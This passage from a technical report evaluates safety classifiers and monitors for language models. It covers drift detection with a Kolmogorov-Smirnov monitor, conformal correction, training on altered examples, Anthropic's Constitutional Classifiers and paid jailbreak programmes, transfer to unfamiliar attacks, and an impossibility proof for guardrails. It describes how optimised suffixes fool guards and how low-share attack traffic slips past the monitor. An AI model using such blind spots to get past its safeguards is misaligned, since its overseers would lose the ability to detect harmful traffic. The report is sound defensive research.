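4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit.

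The measure in the third step is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores that are at most $x$, and $F_{w}(x)$ the same share for the window. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{w}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|$$

Suppose the reference scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, and the scores in the window are 0.04, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The table shows the gap at some of these values.

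| $x$ | Reference scores up to $x$ | Window scores up to $x$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 0.08 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |

The largest gap is at 0.20, so $D = 0.8$.

Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless messages without any shift and recorded the highest $D$ in each stream. The monitor's limit is the 97th percentile of these 50 values, which is uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the two highest. A textbook significance limit would not suit this monitor, because it assumes a single comparison, while the monitor makes a new one after every message.

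### How quickly the monitor reacted

Leong tested the monitor on five kinds of shift and four classifiers: the fine-tuned encoders DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless messages followed by 300 from a shifted source. With 20 random repetitions and two window sizes, this made 800 runs.

Leong counts a run as a control-validated detection if the alarm comes after the shift begins and a parallel stream without a shift raises no alarm. The monitor achieved this in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It missed no shifts in the other 106 runs, but raised an alarm before the shift began, on the unshifted stream, or both.

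With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 messages after the shift began, compared with 45.6 for a window of 200. The next table gives the average delay in messages for both window sizes together.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
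| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

How quickly a monitor detects a shift depends on the classifier. DeBERTa's monitor took longest to detect the optimised suffixes, which Leong had designed to fool DeBERTa, while Llama Guard's detected them fastest. The delays for the paraphrases and Singlish texts are less reliable because those texts include the refusals described earlier.

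The delays are so short because of how $D$ is calculated. If every shifted message scores higher than every reference message, a window of 100 messages has a $D$ of at least $k/100$ once it contains $k$ shifted messages. In a related test, Leong's limit for DeBERTa was 0.292, which such a stream would reach after about 30 shifted messages.

In ordinary traffic, only some messages would change. If the new kind makes up 5% of messages, it can add only about 0.05 to $D$, however long the monitor runs. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only when the new kind made up at least 20% of messages. The monitor would therefore miss a rise in harmful messages from 0.1% to 1%. In the same simulation, CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a new kind that made up 4% of messages after about 930 messages.

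### What sets off the alarm

The main limitation of the 800 runs is that the reference messages were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful. Even a perfect guard gives harmful messages higher scores, and this alone triggers the alarm. The test therefore measured how quickly the monitor detects a change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

The monitor can miss a shift when the attacks behind it fool the guard. Leong also streamed 22 attacks whose optimised suffixes had made DeBERTa score them as safe. The scores resembled those of harmless messages, so the monitor on DeBERTa missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. The software cut off the suffix in four of the 22 attacks, but this should have made the shift easier to detect. Most of the suffixes did not fool Llama Guard, and the monitor on it raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

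This suggests comparing two guards. Leong took 49 attacks that DeBERTa scored as safe and compared its scores with those of two other classifiers, flagging an attack when the two scores differed by more than they do for 95% of clean texts. The comparison with Llama Guard flagged 37 of the attacks, and the one with Text-Moderation flagged 46. This method can't reveal an attack that both guards miss, and at this setting it would flag around 5% of ordinary messages. But it could help the bank choose which messages to label. If one in 2,000 passed messages is harmful, someone reading them at random would have to check about 2,000 to find one.

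False alarms are a problem for the score monitor too. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of unshifted 500-message streams raised an alarm, depending on the classifier. If the bank receives 10,000 messages a day, it would have 20 such streams and, if they are independent, a 33% to 86% chance of at least one false alarm a day. The true rates may be higher, because Leong used the same pool of messages to set the limits and to test them.

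Those streams came from a single dataset. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including program code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's rate of false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The 23.4% figure may still be too low for real traffic, because Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

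### Correcting verdicts after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct the guard with conformal prediction, which gives each text a set of possible labels. The sets are meant to contain the correct label for a chosen share of texts, called the coverage, which is 90% here.

For each labelled calibration text, the method subtracts from 1 the probability that the guard assigned to the correct label. It then finds the value $q$ that about 90% of the results do not exceed. The set for a new text contains every label with a probability of at least $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.3, a text with an 80% probability of being harmful gets the set "harmful". A text with a 60% probability gets an empty set, because neither label reaches 70%. The system abstains when the set is empty or contains both labels.

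The 90% holds only if new texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts. Under covariate shift, the method can give more weight to calibration texts that resemble the new ones:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

These densities are unknown, so Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old texts from new ones by their embeddings and calculated the weights from its output. This failed for three of the four classifiers. The embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with only a few hundred texts, the regression could separate old from new perfectly. It then assigned every calibration text a near-zero probability of being new, so all of them received the minimum weight of 0.1. Weighting all the texts equally is the same as not weighting them, so the correction had almost no effect.

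A common check on such weights is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 300 texts, each with a weight of 0.1, this is $30^2/3 = 300$, the highest possible value. A high value is usually reassuring, but here it shows that the method has not singled out any relevant texts.

On paraphrases, DeBERTa's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%, and the correction raised it to 78.5%. Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to about 18%, and the correction added only 1.5 points. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before the regression made perfect separation harder and raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how compression affected coverage under the other shifts.

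Better weights alone would not fix this test, because all the calibration texts were harmless and Leong labelled all the new ones harmful. The change was therefore not a pure covariate shift, and no weighting of harmless texts can show how often the guard misjudges harmful ones. Coverage can also rise because the sets get larger, since a set with both labels always contains the correct one. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so the improved coverage could mean that it left many more messages undecided.

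## Training on altered examples and its limits

Leong's correction changes how an application uses a guard's scores without changing the guard. A developer can also prepare the guard in advance through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of some training texts to the training data. Unlike Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training, data augmentation relies on a correct label for every text.

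### The procedure

The bank could prepare its guard for altered text as follows:

1. Collect or generate both off-topic and permitted messages.
2. Set some of these seeds aside for testing, so that no message has one version in training and another in the test.
3. Choose some transformations for training, such as typos and missing spaces, and keep others for the test, such as text typed in the wrong keyboard layout.
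4. Alter off-topic and permitted training messages alike, and give each altered message the label of its seed.
5. Retrain the guard on the original and altered messages together.
6. Test it on the reserved seeds, altered with both groups of transformations.

The invented results below show what can go wrong without steps 3 and 4.

| Altered messages in training | Trained transformations: off-topic caught | Trained transformations: permitted flagged | New transformations: off-topic caught | New transformations: permitted flagged |
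|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% | 55% | 2% |
| Off-topic only | 97% | 85% | 80% | 65% |
| Off-topic and permitted | 93% | 3% | 68% | 4% |

If the bank tested the last guard only on typos and missing spaces, it would report a 33-point gain in recall, but the gain is only 13 points on transformations kept out of training.

The second guard has the highest recall in both tests, but it flags 85% of permitted messages with typos. Every altered message in its training data was off-topic, so it learned to treat strange spelling as a sign that a message is off-topic, much as the Granite Guardian models do with leetspeak.

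Oblakov and colleagues used this kind of recipe to train HiveTraceGuard-Pro. About 11% of its training data, or 52,493 texts, consists of disguised text and machine-written attacks with harmless counterparts. These additions include harmful and harmless text, and both requests and replies. They trained the model on eight transformations and kept three others for testing.

Training on a transformation does not guarantee that the guard will handle it well. The wrong keyboard layout was one of the eight transformations used in training, yet the guard still raised many false alarms on it.

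### How Anthropic generated its training data

The most detailed published case is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. In the main automated test, the forbidden content was information about chemical weapons, and the permitted categories included school chemistry and the uses of common medicines.

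A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote queries for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then varied the texts by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, applying known jailbreak styles, and combining these changes. They also added a large set of ordinary harmless text from outside contractors.

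Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers without the texts generated from the harmless rules but kept the general pool of harmless text. Including the generated texts improved detection by more than 40% at a fixed false positive rate. This is probably because a classifier trained without them gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking those questions, so more attacks score below it.

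More generated data did not always help. Sharma and colleagues also trained an earlier version of their classifier on attacks from an automated attacker, but left these out of the later version. The supposedly harmless examples this process produced were too close to the forbidden categories for their labels to be reliable.

The researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Some of its success on disguised text may therefore come from recognising the use of a code rather than the content behind it. Blocking coded communication is a defensible policy for a chatbot, but it would suit a programming assistant less well.

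### Detection, refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and paid people to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No submitted method got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

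The next version had an expanded set of harmless rules, reset thresholds and more transformations. The test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose methods and transformations were absent from the augmentation. The protected model alone blocked 14% of these attempts, and the system with the classifiers blocked 95%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%.

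The 95% is good evidence of transfer, with some reservations. All the attempts targeted the same ten questions, so the test covers many disguises but little variety in content. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds to maximise detection on their own collection of jailbreak attempts. The new transformations changed the requests but not necessarily the answers. The output classifier did better on this test than on familiar attacks, perhaps because some disguises made the model's answers look odd.

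False alarms were more common in chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier exam collection. An operator whose users are chemists would therefore see far more refusals than average.

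### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues generated training data the same way but changed what the classifier receives and when it runs. The table compares their systems, with compute shown relative to the older design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
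|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system needs about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier does, because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

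The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is still about 12%. The forbidden questions and payments also changed between rounds.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the difference.

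The exchange classifier needed no special training method. Its advantage came from the additional context, which altered training examples cannot give a classifier that receives only the answer.

### Transfer to unfamiliar attacks

Before Anthropic's work, researchers had noticed that guards may learn only the attacks they train on. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark that IBM researchers presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, compared 18 defences. It concluded that some cannot handle new attacks because their developers tuned them to a narrow set of jailbreaks. SmoothLLM, for example, was designed only for machine-optimised attacks, which it tries to break up by making several randomly altered copies of each prompt. It also flagged many ordinary questions.

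Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give detailed results for 15 defences in a later version of the paper. They trained four classifiers on one group of datasets, then tested them on new texts from that group and on datasets left out of training. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the reported recall, precision and numbers of texts.

| Classifier | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Familiar harmless flagged | Unfamiliar harmless flagged |
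|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 62% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| BERT | 92% | 75% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 86% | 76% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96% | 91% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92% | 94% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

All four classifiers that the researchers trained (the first four rows) caught fewer unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones. "Familiar" refers only to those classifiers' training data, but Llama Guard 2, which Meta had trained separately, also dropped 23 points, so the unfamiliar attacks may have been harder for some guards.

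DeBERTa caught far more unfamiliar attacks than the much larger Llama Guard 2. Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets may cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough for small classifiers to suffice, or they may be too narrow to show the advantages of larger models. Later tests on sources left out of training, such as Fomin's, make the first explanation harder to accept for injections and jailbreaks in general.

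*Antares-Smaug* (2026) fine-tuned a model called Laya on one family of attacks at a time and compared it with a control model that received the same number of additional, unaltered examples. Training on one family of inserted sentences lowered that family's success rate by 22.1 points relative to the control. It also lowered the success rate of a second family of inserted sentences by 17.9 points and that of unfamiliar inserted sentences by 30 points. The reduction for attacks that changed Unicode characters was only 2.2 points.

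The model had apparently learned to resist a particular form of attack, in which a sentence in the text names one of the possible answers. The small effect on Unicode changes would be weaker evidence of this if those attacks rarely worked before training. Training can also do harm, since training on another family of altered examples made one group of unfamiliar attacks 6.2 points more successful.

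Ordinary noise shows a similar pattern. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that training embedding models on altered characters helped only with altered characters. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors protected against character noise just as well and also kept the models robust to changes in words. This result favours training on varied transformations, as do Sharma and colleagues' experiments, in which adding transformations generally improved detection.

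Some defences transfer almost completely. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, so that the protected model itself rejects attacks. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when trained on three attack families. Both versions also refused about 10% of the prompts in a test of excessive caution. The defence may transfer because the protected model already recovers the meaning of many disguised requests, so the defence does not have to learn each disguise. Nayan and colleagues' detector also transferred well, but it uses the links between queries rather than their wording.

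Results were less encouraging when Anthropic fine-tuned the protected model itself on successful attacks. In Sharma and colleagues' preliminary experiments, this training did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to program code. A good result on one group of transformations left out of training is therefore weak evidence about a very different group. A developer can learn more by leaving out one whole family at a time, such as all character changes or all changes of wording.

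### Fixed tests and adaptive adversaries

A transformation kept out of training is new to the guard, but the tester still chooses the texts in advance, and they stay the same whatever the guard does. An adaptive adversary changes its texts in response to the guard. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the attacker learns from every attempt while the defence usually learns nothing.

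Repeated attempts matter even without learning. Suppose a guard blocks 95% of attacks in a fixed test. If someone makes 50 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

As with the camouflaged prompts, attempts are rarely independent, so an attacker who only repeats similar ones will probably do worse than if they were. An attacker who abandons whatever fails can do better, though an operator can limit the number of attempts or suspend the account.

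*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that prompt-injection defences that did well on fixed tests have failed against adaptive attacks. One reported cause is training on generated attacks that cover too few strategies. Adding a newly discovered attack to the training data may therefore stop close variants but not attacks that use other strategies.

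Paying people to attack a guard is one way to run an adaptive test, but the result depends on who takes part and how long they try. Nobody in Cunningham and colleagues' paid programme found a method that obtained answers to all the forbidden questions from the two-stage system that had no probe. Experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Vassilev's proof

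Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that developers can never block every attack, no matter how many examples and rules they add. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* has published his proof that, for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that can defeat it.

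An earlier version by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts an incompleteness theorem, a result about true statements that a given system of rules cannot prove. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the prompt $x$. The argument concerns the statement

$$K(x) > n$$

which means that no program of $n$ bits or fewer prints $x$. It has four steps:

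1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many programs have at most $n$ bits, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker, a program that confirms only true statements for which there is a valid proof, could confirm it for one of them. Another program could then search through all forbidden prompts and proofs until the checker confirmed a case, and print that prompt.
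4. The search program needs a fixed number of bits, $c$, plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. For large $n$, this is less than $n$. A short program would then print a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

For example, if $n$ is 1,000,000 and $c$ is 10,000, storing $n$ takes about 20 bits, so the search program is about 10,020 bits long. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for this $n$, although it is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and gives a second version of the theorem for models that accept prompts of limited length.

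The last step, from a statement that the checker cannot confirm to a prompt that the guard lets through, is open to question. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a guard can block a prompt without knowing that length. A guard that blocks every message is useless, but it stops all the forbidden ones. A guard can also perfectly enforce a simple rule, such as blocking every message that contains the word "poem". The conclusion therefore seems to need a further assumption about the policy, for example that it depends on meaning in a way no program can fully decide.

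*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a related argument that accounts for false alarms. It considers a guardrail that decides whether an agent may run a program. If danger depends on what programs do, the paper argues, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A guardrail can still avoid missing any dangerous programs by blocking everything, or avoid false alarms by blocking nothing.

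Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, it shows only that a successful prompt exists, not how hard it is to find. The search could take an hour or exceed any attacker's resources. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. He recommends constant searches for new attacks, regular updates and preparations to limit the damage. According to Help Net Security, he aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

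The effort an attack requires has to be measured by experiment. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, participants found four methods that obtained answers to all the forbidden questions from the older design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. The only such method against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody found one against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. These figures apply to particular people, questions and tools, and better automated attackers could carry out the same search with much less effort.
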